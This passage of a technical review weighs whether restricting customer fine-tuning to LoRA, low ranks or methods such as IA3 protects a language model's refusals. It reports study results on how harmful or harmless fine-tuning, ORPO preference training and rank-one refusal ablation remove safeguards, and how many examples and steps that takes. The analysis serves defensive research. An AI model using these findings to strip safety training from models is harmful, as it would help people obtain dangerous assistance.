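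The product may also overstate the models' capability. A model that guessed at random among four options would score about 0.25 on the knowledge test, so if it complied with every request, its product would be about 0.25. Multiplying the two scores also assumes that a model answers dangerous open-ended questions as accurately as harmless multiple-choice ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overestimate the danger if that assumption fails. They chose this measure because they knew of no public benchmark of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing one would be a security risk.

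Some evidence suggests that the assumption fails. The team asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another model rate its written answers. After harmful tuning, the 8B model's score fell from 0.93 to 0.70 and the 405B model's from 0.97 to 0.92, although their scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests had not changed. Lermen and colleagues found that their models kept their general ability, but they measured it only with multiple-choice tests, which may have missed a similar loss.

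The LoRA experiments show how easily someone can remove a model's refusals, which matters more as the model's knowledge becomes more dangerous. None of them tests whether the harmful answers would work. Lermen and colleagues had a person read the answers, but only to count refusals. Rosati and colleagues relied on a classifier that could not reliably tell harmful text from nonsense. A criminal would need answers that are correct, complete and specific to their situation, which the biology tests of Wallace and colleagues come closer to measuring.

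How far this carries over to much larger models is also uncertain. Size did not seem to make refusals harder to remove from the 405B model, since 20 training steps on a single machine with eight high-end GPUs raised its attack success rate to 80 per cent. But it was the only model in the study with more than 72 billion parameters, and it dates from 2024. Dombrowski and colleagues also note that the Llama and Qwen models had limited safeguards, of the kind that developers add by training on good answers and on comparisons between answers. Stronger methods might work better, though the team points out that earlier attempts at tamper-resistant training have proved fairly brittle.

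### A rank-one edit against a trained adapter

The same study provides a direct test of the argument that rank is the wrong thing to limit. Besides training adapters, Dombrowski and colleagues used refusal ablation, a rank-one edit from Arditi and colleagues that suppresses a model's refusal direction without training.

In the Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the ablation edit, a rank-one change to each matrix, raised the attack success rate on the biology questions to between 98 and 100 per cent. The rank-64 adapters trained on harmful examples reached 73 to 98 per cent. Ablation also left the trivia scores within about one point of the originals, while the adapters lowered them by 5 to 23 points.

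The two methods edited different sets of matrices, so this is not a clean comparison of ranks. It still suggests that the adapters fell short because training on 51 examples produced a poor solution, and that a higher rank would probably not have helped much. Ablation failed on the smallest Qwen model, where the team could not find a suitable direction, and they could not make a good ablated version of the 405B model.

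### Harmless data and screening

Restricting customization to adapters might still reduce accidental damage to safety training, which was smaller than the damage from deliberate attacks in the tests by Qi and colleagues. Dombrowski and colleagues tested for accidental damage with LoRA and saw much larger effects. They trained on either 50 or 1,000 conversations from a public dataset, using only those with safe responses.

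After training on 1,000 of these harmless examples, Llama 8B complied with 86 per cent of the biology questions, up from zero, compared with 73 per cent after training on the 51 harmful examples. The 405B model rose from 3 to 77 per cent with 1,000 harmless examples and to 60 per cent with 50, and Qwen 72B rose from 21 to 94 and 97 per cent. The smallest Llama reached 26 per cent with the larger harmless set, compared with 58 per cent with harmful data. Many of the harmless training conversations contained explicit refusals of harmful requests, which makes the increase in compliance harder to explain.

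This is strong evidence that an adapter-only interface does not by itself prevent accidental damage, at least at rank 64, but weaker evidence about how often such damage happens to real customers. Most companies do not fine-tune on conversations about dangerous topics, even safe conversations, and training on product questions or support requests might affect refusals differently. The toolkit also includes an automatic search for training settings, so the results may differ from what a customer using the defaults would get.

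Lermen, Dombrowski and Rosati all trained on machines they controlled, with nobody checking their data. In a hosted service, the provider could read the 51 harmful examples before training, and a competent filter would probably catch most of them because they pair openly harmful requests with compliant answers. But a filter that looks for harmful answers would find none in the harmless sets if the dataset's own safety labels were right. The GPT-3.5 evidence does not settle how well screening works either. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their attack before publishing and warned that the company might since have added protections, so their result describes the service only as it was in 2023. Later attacks on commercial services test screening more directly.

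One paper suggests that LoRA can hinder an attack that uses only harmless data. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) describes such an attack on 16 models, 13 of them open. The paper used full fine-tuning for the open models because LoRA had been "insufficient to modify refusal behaviors in certain models" in preliminary tests. If that holds up, restricting customers to adapters would help against attacks that are hardest to detect by reading their data.

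But the remark is about preliminary tests on some of the models. Dombrowski and colleagues used LoRA and 50 to 1,000 harmless examples to remove most refusals from several large models. The two attacks used different data and models, and possibly different ranks, any of which could explain the disagreement. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train the same model on the same data with LoRA and with full fine-tuning.

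## Experiments that compare LoRA with broader and narrower tuning methods

Three teams have each compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, using the same models and training examples for both methods. Their results varied with the kind of model, the training data and how they measured harm.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, found LoRA less safe than full fine-tuning. They studied vision-language models, which developers build by connecting an image encoder to an existing chat model and training the combination on tasks such as answering questions about pictures. To see how this training affects refusals, they sent the same harmful text requests, without images, to the chat model Vicuna and to LLaVA-v1.5, a vision-language model built on Vicuna. They compared versions of LLaVA trained on the same data with full fine-tuning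 and with LoRA. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered without a stock refusal phrase, on two public sets, AdvBench and the 200 unsafe questions in XSTest.

| Version | 7B, AdvBench | 7B, XSTest | 13B, AdvBench | 13B, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, before image training | 3.3 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 6.5 | 26.5 | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| LoRA | 10.6 | 31.0 | 4.4 | 14.5 |
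| Full fine-tuning, cleaned data | 5.8 | 22.5 | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| LoRA, cleaned data | 6.0 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 10.5 |

On the original data, LoRA did worse in all four columns, but the gaps are small in absolute terms. For the 13B model on AdvBench, the difference is about a dozen answers out of 520.

Zong and colleagues then ran a safety classifier over LLaVA's training data, which was supposed to be harmless. It flagged 247 examples, including sexual material, insults aimed at religions and jailbreak prompts, and they suspect it missed others. When they removed the flagged examples and trained again, LoRA and full fine-tuning scored about the same, each ahead in two of the four columns. They suggest that LoRA learns more from a small amount of data than full fine-tuning does, and so was more affected by the few unsafe examples. Even with cleaned data, both versions complied more often than Vicuna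 in every column.

A LoRA-only rule would therefore not have protected these models, and it would have made them slightly worse if a few harmful examples had slipped through. The evidence is limited because matching refusal phrases counts any answer without an apology as a successful attack, and because Vicuna was easy to mislead before tuning. When the team added an instruction to begin the answer by agreeing, the untuned 13B Vicuna complied with half of the AdvBench requests.

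Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, found the opposite for image generators. They took Stable Diffusion models that various safety methods had altered to stop them from drawing things such as nudity or violence, tuned the models on harmless, unrelated pictures, and checked whether the unsafe images came back. The unsafe images returned with many of the methods, although the pictures still looked good and a provider would have had little reason to notice. For most of the sturdier safety methods, LoRA preserved safety better than full fine-tuning. The methods that were already weak failed under both.

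Their measure makes the size of LoRA's advantage hard to judge. They define robustness as

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the rise in the model's harmfulness score after tuning. No change gives 0.5. If $\Delta$ is in percentage points, as the harmfulness score seems to be, a rise of one point gives 0.27 and a rise of five points gives less than 0.01. The score then hardly separates a modest loss of safety from a complete one, and a difference of only a few points could put LoRA well ahead. The image classifiers behind it are reasonably reliable, since they agreed with the majority view of three human annotators on most of a 250-image sample.

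The type of training data could explain why the two results differ. Harmful examples directly train the model to comply with harmful requests, so a method that learns efficiently from few examples does more damage. Harmless examples do not, so any loss of safety is a side effect of changing the model, which LoRA may do less of. This fits the findings that LoRA did worse on LLaVA's original data, tied on the cleaned data and did better in *SPQR*. But the models also differ. A chat model that stops refusing has changed how it responds to a request, while an image generator that draws nudity again has recovered an ability that its developers tried to remove, so a result for one may not apply to the other.

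### Seven methods on the same harmful data

Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct comparison on four open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral, GLM4 and Gemma 2. They took 390 unsafe questions in 13 categories from an earlier study, added a harmful answer and a refusal to each, and trained every model on this set with six methods. Four of the methods train the model to imitate the harmful answers. These are LoRA, two variants of it called QLoRA and AdaLoRA, and IA3, which only rescales internal signals. QLoRA trains a LoRA adapter while storing the frozen weights at 4 bits, and AdaLoRA gives more of the available rank to the matrices that seem to matter most.

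The other two, DPO (direct preference optimization) and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), learn from pairs of answers, and here the team marked the harmful answer as the preferred one and the refusal as the rejected one. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as a reference. ORPO does without the reference and adds a preference term to ordinary imitation:

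$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{preference}}.$$

The preference term shrinks as the odds of the preferred answer, $P/(1-P)$, grow relative to those of the rejected one. ORPO therefore trains the model both to produce the harmful answer and to avoid the refusal.

DPO and ORPO specify what training rewards but not which weights may change. Zhang and colleagues used both to train only a rank-16 LoRA adapter, with the same configuration as their plain LoRA runs, so an adapter-only interface would permit these updates. For comparison, they also ran full fine-tuning on the harmful answers.

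The table gives the attack success rate in per cent on their 1,900 test questions.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | GLM4 | Gemma 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 35 | 53 | 25 | 2 | 29 |
| IA3 | 52 | 56 | 34 | 2 | 36 |
| DPO | 41 | 60 | 43 | 23 | 42 |
| AdaLoRA | 76 | 73 | 49 | 2 | 50 |
| QLoRA | 68 | 76 | 64 | 11 | 55 |
| LoRA | 74 | 78 | 75 | 9 | 59 |
| Full fine-tuning | 74 | 79 | 80 | 51 | 71 |
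| ORPO | 76 | 77 | 69 | 80 | 75 |

LoRA was within about one percentage point of full fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and about five points behind on GLM4. Gaps of this size mean little because of the automatic judges' error rate. Full fine-tuning's lead in the average comes almost entirely from Gemma 2.

LoRA also needed very little data. Zhang and colleagues varied the training set from 1 to 30 examples per category. On every model except Gemma 2, 13 examples in total were enough for a large rise in harmful answers, and beyond 65 the results changed little. AdaLoRA and ORPO needed more examples to reach their full effect. This is consistent with LoRA learning efficiently from small sets, but the team did not vary the amount of data for full fine-tuning, so the experiment cannot show that LoRA is more efficient than full fine-tuning.

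The Gemma 2 results are the best evidence here that restricting tuning to an adapter can make a difference. When the model was trained to imitate the same harmful answers with both methods, full fine-tuning raised its attack success rate from 2 to 51 per cent, while LoRA raised it only to 9. A provider that tested only LoRA on this model might have concluded that its refusals were safe. But ORPO reached 80 per cent with an adapter of the same rank, training less than 1 per cent as many parameters as full fine-tuning. The adapter therefore had enough capacity to remove the refusals, but plain imitation did not find the change that removes them.

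It is less certain why ORPO succeeded. Zhang and colleagues examined Gemma 2 with the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate signals into the words they most resemble. For one unsafe question, the later layers pointed to words of apology both before tuning and after plain LoRA. After DPO they pointed to hesitant words, and after ORPO to harmful content. The team concludes that DPO only suppresses the refusal, while ORPO also supplies a harmful answer in its place. That explanation is reasonable, but it rests on one example for each method. The training runs also differed in learning rate, which was 0.0002 for the imitation methods and 0.00003 for the preference methods, and the two groups used different software libraries. The team mostly kept the libraries' default settings, so a search for better settings might have made plain LoRA more effective on Gemma 2.

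Results were similar with a second, smaller harmful dataset of 100 examples from an earlier study. ORPO averaged 61 per cent, LoRA 48 and QLoRA 47, while AdaLoRA, DPO and IA3 had little effect. ORPO was again the only one of the six adapter methods to work on Gemma 2, where it reached 54 per cent.

ORPO also did little damage to the models' general abilities. Their average score on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, reading and common sense was 74.7 before tuning, 73.6 after ORPO and 68.5 after LoRA. Part of the drop after LoRA was due to formatting, because more than a fifth of the LoRA-tuned Llama 3.1's answers on the reading test did not follow the required layout and the scoring software marked them wrong.

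These results suggest that the value of a LoRA restriction depends partly on who chooses the training objective. Someone who trains adapters on their own machine can choose ORPO, and a rule that accepts only rank-16 adapters would not stop them. In a hosted service, the provider chooses the objective. If it offers only imitation training, customers cannot run ORPO, and restricting them to LoRA might considerably reduce the damage on a model like Gemma 2. The restriction would have achieved almost nothing on the other three models, so a provider would have to test its own model to find out whether it helps. The provider would lose the benefit if it also offered preference training such as ORPO.

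### Narrower methods on harmless data

Even if LoRA offers little protection, a method that trains fewer parameters might offer more. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, compared LoRA with IA3, prompt tuning and P-tuning on data without harmful intent. They trained four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and an older Gemma) on general conversations, about 20,800 examples at a time. They varied the dataset, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the training objective, and ran each combination three times. They then gave each tuned model the 330 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues. The safety score is the percentage of answers that a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged safe.

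Safety fell by an average of 2.6 points across all runs, which was not statistically significant. The methods differed more clearly, with IA3 leaving models safer than prompt tuning or P-tuning, and LoRA leaving them safer than P-tuning. IA3's results also varied least from run to run.

Prompt tuning did more damage than LoRA or IA3, although it trains fewer parameters. With 20 learned vectors of 4,096 numbers each, it trains 81,920 parameters, or about 0.001 per cent of an 8-billion-parameter model. LoRA and IA3 both train several times as many. Taraghi and colleagues suggest that learned vectors alter the model's input directly and may bypass its safeguards, whereas adapters leave more of the original behaviour in place. They did not test that explanation.

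A smaller experiment varied the settings of each method, using one dataset and one training objective. The table shows the change in safety score in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

| Method | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4, 8, 16 | +4.9 | +6.1 | +7.1 |
| Prompt tuning, 20, 50, 100 vectors | −6.3 | −8.2 | −13.2 |
| P-tuning, 20, 50, 100 vectors | −15.3 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

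IA3 made the score about one point safer, whichever of two sets of signals it rescaled. Safety rose slightly with each increase in LoRA's rank. Prompt tuning became more harmful as the number of vectors grew. P-tuning was the least safe of all with 20 vectors, but with 50 or 100 it was slightly safer than the untuned models. The models tuned with 50 and 100 vectors also lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on the study's multiple-choice questions about social bias. Some of the recovery in safety may therefore come from confused answers, which can still count as safe, rather than from preserved refusals.

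The team found no significant difference between any two settings, but this is weak evidence that the settings perform alike. With only four models, their pairwise test cannot return a p-value below 0.125, however consistent the results are.

LoRA's rising safety scores are also weaker evidence for low-risk customization than they seem. One of the four models, Mistral, had no dedicated safety training and gave safe answers to only 55 per cent of the harmful requests before tuning, so it had far more room to improve than Llama 3, which started at 94 per cent. Taraghi and colleagues report that LoRA and IA3 often made Mistral safer, while Llama stayed stable and the other two models changed little under these methods. Much of the average gain probably comes from Mistral learning to answer more safely, which does not show that LoRA preserves refusals a developer has already trained into a model.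 The older Gemma became significantly less safe on average across all the methods.

The team discarded 29 of the 264 tuned models, ten because they crashed or produced invalid output and 19 because they had become much worse at conversation. Thirteen of those 19 were prompt-tuned Llama 3 models. Removing them is sensible because nobody would deploy such models, but it means prompt tuning's average covers only the runs that still worked.

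To check Llama Guard's ratings, Taraghi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 19,800 of the answers. GPT-4.1 ranked the methods in the same order, from worst to best: P-tuning, prompt tuning, IA3, LoRA. It rated 21 per cent of the answers after IA3 unsafe, against 16 per cent after LoRA. IA3 looks worse than LoRA here, although it looked far better under attack. This is probably because IA3 changed the models very little. By Llama Guard's count, 19 per cent of the untuned models' answers were unsafe, and 18 per cent were unsafe after IA3.

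The ranking was largely the same when the team trained on programming exercises. Safety fell compared with the untuned models, mostly because of the prompt-based methods, and the results did not differ significantly from those of matching runs trained on conversations.

LoRA's mild effects here seem to conflict with the 86 per cent compliance that Dombrowski and colleagues measured in Llama 8B after harmless LoRA training. But that experiment used rank-64 adapters and conversations that included dangerous topics, while Taraghi and colleagues used ranks 4 to 16 and general conversations. Rank might explain part of the gap, but higher ranks did not worsen the effects within the range Taraghi and colleagues tested.

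In the Qwen2.5 case in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, broad misbehaviour fell as the LoRA rank rose, so this case doesn't support a lower cap on rank either.

*Efficiency vs. Alignment* includes no full fine-tuning runs, so it ranks the small methods only against each other. Taraghi and colleagues note that Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that some of these methods may disturb safety more than full fine-tuning does. Taken with the results on harmful data, this makes the number of trained parameters a poor guide to how much a method damages safety. What the method can change and what the training rewards matter more. Prompt tuning trains the fewest parameters but did more damage than LoRA on harmless data. ORPO trained under a hundredth as many parameters as full fine-tuning, yet it removed refusals that full fine-tuning only partly removed.

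### The safety case for IA3

IA3 is the most promising narrow method in these experiments because it had the smallest effect under deliberate attack and the most consistent results on harmless data. A provider might reasonably consider offering it instead of LoRA.

There is also a theoretical reason to take it seriously. The argument against rank caps relies on LoRA being able to make any rank-one change to a matrix, including one that suppresses a refusal direction. IA3 cannot do that. In a feed-forward block, which is made up of many small units called neurons, the output with IA3 is

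$$h = \sum_i l_i\, s_i\, w_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of neuron $i$ for the current input, $w_i$ is the pattern that the neuron adds to the output, and $l_i$ is the learned factor. Training can strengthen or mute a neuron, but it cannot give that neuron a new pattern or cancel a direction that many neurons share without also changing whatever else they do. If refusal depends on such a shared direction, IA3 may struggle to remove it cleanly.

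If refusal depends heavily on a few neurons, IA3 is well suited to switching them off, since setting $l_i$ to zero removes neuron $i$. Earlier work that Taraghi and colleagues cite found safety-related neurons, mainly in the deeper layers of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B and in the first and last layers of Gemma 7B. It is therefore unclear from the mathematics whether IA3 can remove refusals.

The attack results are also inconclusive. IA3's average attack success rate was 36 per cent, only seven points higher than for the untuned models, and Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as minimal. But the effect varied by model. Llama 3.1's rate rose from 35 to 52 per cent, which is about 320 more unsafe answers on the 1,900 questions. Mistral's rose by three points, GLM4's by nine, and Gemma 2's not at all. IA3 can evidently weaken some models' safety, and an attacker needs only one such model.

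The IA3 result may also reflect the training settings. Zhang and colleagues ran IA3 at the default settings and state that it needs no hyperparameters, the choices that a person makes before training starts. But it does have a learning rate, and they used the same one as for LoRA, which may have been too low for IA3 to learn much. With Adam, the usual optimizer, each step changes a trained number by roughly the learning rate at most. Assuming batches of eight, five passes through 390 examples would take about 244 steps, which could move a scaling factor from 1 to somewhere between 0.95 and 1.05. Even with one example per step, the factor could move by only about 0.4. IA3 could therefore look harmless because the training hardly changed the model. The general ability scores are consistent with this, since their average barely moved after IA3, from 74.7 to 74.4.

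IA3 stayed weak as the harmful set grew from 13 to 390 examples, but the harmless experiments, which represented ordinary customers, used more than 50 times as many. An interface that allowed an honest customer that much training would allow an attacker the same amount, and neither team tested IA3 with harmful data on that scale.

Neither team tested IA3 against an adaptive attacker. Taraghi and colleagues studied customers with no harmful intent. Zhang and colleagues trained IA3 with the plain imitation objective and tried the preference objective, which proved strongest, only with LoRA. On Gemma 2, plain LoRA looked almost as harmless as IA3 until the team changed the objective, so IA3 might also become more harmful under a different objective.

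IA3 has probably had little attention from attackers because few people use it. Taraghi and colleagues collected the configuration files of 49,982 adapters from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, and found that 48,007 used LoRA and only 100, or 0.2 per cent, used IA3. A lack of known attacks on IA3 would therefore not be strong evidence that it resists them.

A hosting provider could still use IA3 to limit harmful fine-tuning, because it controls the learning rate, the objective and the number of steps, and could fix them at values where harmful data have little effect. Those values might also prevent honest customers from teaching the model anything, so the provider would have to test harmful and benign data with identical settings. Llama 3.1 would be the obvious model to test first, since IA3 weakened its safety even when no attacker tuned the settings.

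## Experiments on how much each method can teach a model

IA3 may have looked safe because the training hardly changed the model. A limit on fine-tuning is worth having only if customers can still teach the model what they need. How much a method can teach also matters for misuse, because some attackers want the model to learn things it doesn't know.

### Old abilities and new ones

Safety studies usually check whether a tuned model is still useful by giving it general tests of knowledge, mathematics and reading. Scores on such tests hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues tuned models with IA3. That doesn't show that IA3 could have taught the models anything, since an adapter that had learned nothing would also have left the scores unchanged.

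In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on programming or mathematics, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They measured learning with HumanEval, 164 programming problems in which the model's code has to pass tests, and GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. They measured forgetting by the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

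After 16 passes through a set of programming questions and answers, the fully fine-tuned model scored 41 per cent on the forgetting tests, the rank-256 model 52 and the rank-16 model 61. The rank-16 model did best on this measure, which safety studies tend to report, but it also learned the least programming.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should first choose training settings by how well the model learns its task, as customers do, and then measure safety. They trained adapters of rank 16 and 64 on four chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks with checkable answers such as word problems and yes/no reading questions. Accuracy rose over five passes through the training data for nearly every model and task. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first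 two passes and then less common, and both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they had started. A provider that cut training short to protect refusals might therefore stop when harmful answers are most common and the model has only partly learned the customer's task.

They also found that poor learning can look like a loss of safety. Some models trained to answer with a single letter or word began to answer harmful requests the same way, and Llama Guard rated many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

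### Where LoRA keeps up with full fine-tuning

Biderman and colleagues' learning scores depend heavily on how much the model has to learn. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, using HumanEval for programming and GSM8K for mathematics.

| Training data | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions and answers, 73 million tokens, four passes | 35.8 | 41.7 | 49.8 | 47.0 |
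| Mathematics questions and answers, 103 million tokens, four passes | 58.0 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| Raw program code, 20 billion tokens | 16.2 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematical web pages, 20 billion tokens | 15.8 | 16.3 | 20.2 | 29.3 |

The two question-and-answer datasets resemble what a customer might upload, although both are large. LoRA could match or nearly match full fine-tuning on them, but for programming it needed rank 256, and the more usual ranks of 16 and 64 fell well short. Mathematics was easier to learn at low rank. Biderman and colleagues suggest this is because English word problems are closer to what the model had already read.

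On the raw text, which resembles the data a model is originally trained on, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning at every rank tested. With 20 billion tokens of code, the rank-256 adapter learned about as much as full fine-tuning did from 4 billion.

A small adapter was enough to teach conversational style. Biderman and colleagues also trained on Tülu-v2-mix, about 326,000 examples of conversation, reasoning, science and code. The untrained model scored 2.7 on MT-bench, a test in which GPT-4 marks answers in short conversations. Rank-16 adapters reached between 5.7 and 6.0, and full fine-tuning reached between 5.8 and 5.9. The test has only 80 questions, so it could miss a small difference between the two methods, but both improved the score by a large amount. On the mathematics test, the rank-16 model solved 25 per cent of the problems after two passes through the training data, against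 32 per cent for full fine-tuning, and almost caught up after six.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025, covers models newer than Llama 2 (Llama 3 and Qwen3) and ranks from 1 to 512. The company searched for the best learning rate at each rank and measured how well the model predicted the training text, instead of testing it on problems. High-rank adapters followed almost the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed it for a while, then kept learning more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner they fell behind.

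Thinking Machines Lab concludes that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples, but falls behind once a dataset exceeds what the adapter can hold. The company sells fine-tuning, so it has an interest in this result. Predicting the examples well is also not quite the same as doing the customer's task well. But on very large datasets, the company agrees with Biderman and colleagues, who recommend LoRA for question-and-answer data and not for further training on raw text.

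Both teams found that how much an adapter can learn depends on which matrices it is applied to, as well as on its rank. In Thinking Machines Lab's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices alone learned less than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward matrices, although each had about 250 million parameters. Restricting customers to attention matrices could therefore limit what they can teach a model more than halving the rank would.

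Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, the model attempted mathematics problems and the training rewarded correct answers. Rank-1 adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning did. The company explains this by counting information. A right-or-wrong reward carries about one bit, however long the answer is, and the run on one problem set used roughly 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each:

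$$10{,}000 \times 32 = 320{,}000 \text{ bits}.$$

A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has nearly three million parameters, many more than it would need to store that.

By the same count, a rank-1 adapter should also be large enough for the kind of attack Wallace and colleagues used on gpt-oss, which removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. However, Thinking Machines Lab tested only mathematics.

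### How much an adapter can hold

The same kind of count gives a rough comparison of the narrower methods. Thinking Machines Lab cites Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who found that neural networks can store about two bits per parameter after long training on artificial data. The table applies that figure to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The IA3 row assumes one factor for each key, value and feed-forward signal.

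| Method | Trained parameters | Approximate capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning, 20 vectors | 82,000 | 160,000 |
| IA3 | 520,000 | 1 million |
| LoRA, rank 1, all large matrices | 2.7 million | 5.5 million |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 44 million | 88 million |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 700 million | 1.4 billion |

Language models usually predict text with a loss of around one bit per token, so a training set of a million tokens takes at most about a million bits to memorize. Learning the general pattern should take less. The next table lists estimates of this upper limit for several jobs, assuming 500 tokens per example where the token count isn't known.

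| Training job | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|
| 13 harmful examples | 6,500 |
| 10,000 messages sorted into ten categories | 33,000 |
| 390 harmful examples | 195,000 |
| 10,000 customer-support conversations | 5 million |
| The programming questions and answers above | 73 million |
| The raw program code above | 20 billion |

When Zhang and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 with LoRA, thirteen harmful examples caused a large rise in harmful answers. By this estimate, even 20 prompt vectors could store that many examples using less than half their capacity. The support conversations would need about five times IA3's capacity. A capacity limit low enough to exclude the harmful examples would therefore also exclude nearly every customer's training data.

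These estimates are crude, as the programming results show. A rank-64 adapter on Llama 2 7B has about 160 million parameters, which should store roughly four times as much information as the 73 million tokens could contain. Yet it solved only 41.7 per cent of the problems, against 47.0 per cent for full fine-tuning after the same number of passes. Something other than storage must have limited the adapter, perhaps the way LoRA learns or the settings. Thinking Machines Lab says it can't yet forecast exactly when LoRA will match full fine-tuning. The estimates are more useful for comparing jobs that differ a hundredfold than for choosing a rank.

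### What IA3 and prompt tuning can teach

By the count above, IA3 or prompt tuning should have room for classification, fixed formats and perhaps a simple house style. They may still be unable to learn these, because both methods restrict the form of a change as well as its size. IA3 can strengthen or mute signals the model already produces, which might be enough to shift it toward one of its existing styles. Using IA3 to teach it a new language or a body of product facts would presumably be much harder.

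The studies that show IA3 to be fairly safe provide little evidence of how much it can teach a model. Zhang and colleagues measured general scores after harmful training, not progress on a customer's task. They did test each method on one useful task, restoring refusals in a model that had lost them. After an ORPO attack on Gemma 2, training on several hundred examples of safe and unsafe answers restored some safety with LoRA, QLoRA, DPO or ORPO. IA3 was not among the methods that helped.

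On this model, IA3 therefore worked poorly for both attack and repair, at least at its default settings. Limited capacity is unlikely to explain its resistance to attack, because its estimated capacity is several times what 390 harmful examples could fill.

Prompt tuning has a longer record on ordinary tasks, mostly with older models. Vu and colleagues (2022), cited by Biderman and colleagues, used it to teach multilingual versions of Google's T5 to summarize text across languages. It helped the models keep their earlier abilities and worked better in larger models. Results with newer chat models look less encouraging for customers, since many of the prompt-tuned Llama 3 models that Taraghi and colleagues discarded had become much worse at conversation. A provider that chose prompt tuning because it trains so few parameters could end up with a service that is both less useful and less safe.

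### Teaching a model what its developer left out

Attackers who want to teach a model new knowledge have a much larger job than those who want it to comply with requests. To study the teaching of new knowledge as cleanly as they could, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used models trained on little text about biological threats. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some of them, they first removed documents that mentioned terms from a list of about 6,000 related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents.

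O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology part of the same multiple-choice set that Dombrowski and colleagues used. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on it, so they dropped the 405 questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43 per cent and the filtered models 34 to 35, where guessing would give 25. On a harder version, in which the model judges each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

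The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the subject. This training ran for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, counting repeats, and took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of it as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after the original training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those methods but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

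O'Brien and colleagues used full fine-tuning in two of their four attack runs and LoRA in the other two. They plotted only the average and spread of all four, so their graphs don't show whether LoRA taught the models less than full fine-tuning. The average may also overstate how well the defence works. The team gives a single learning rate, 0.00002, for these attacks, while Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA usually works best at rates between 0.00005 and 0.0005. If the LoRA runs used 0.00002, they were probably weaker than they could have been and lowered the average.

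The experiment therefore shows that knowledge a model lacks is slow to teach, with or without adapters, but not that a rank cap makes it slower. A count of bits suggests that a cap might, since the papers contain about 150 million distinct tokens, more than a rank-16 adapter on a model of this size could memorize. A rank-64 adapter would have more than enough capacity.

A second experiment by the same team suggests that filtering training data does less to prevent compliance with harmful requests than to keep out knowledge. The team took two of another group's small chat models, one of them trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful material. They then trained both to comply with harmful requests, using 3,900 examples and attacks that included LoRA and full fine-tuning. The filtered model resisted only slightly better. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise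 facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. The models had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the team warns that larger ones may behave differently.

Attackers can also supply information in the prompt instead of teaching it to the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it well. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with the supplied passage defeated every defence they tried. An attacker who has the right document may not need the model to memorize it, and may need little help from the model at all.

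### Whom a tighter limit stops first

Tightening the rank limit hurts customers before it stops attackers from removing refusals. Biderman and colleagues' programming model scored 14 percentage points lower at rank 16 than at rank 256, a loss of more than a quarter of the problems it had solved. Zhang and colleagues still removed most refusals from several models with rank-16 adapters, and Rosati and colleagues did the same to gpt-oss-20b at rank 8. At rank 1, a customer would struggle to teach a model much from written examples, but refusal ablation needs only a rank-one edit. The limit might not affect customers who only want to teach a tone or a set of labels, but it would not hinder an attacker removing refusals either.

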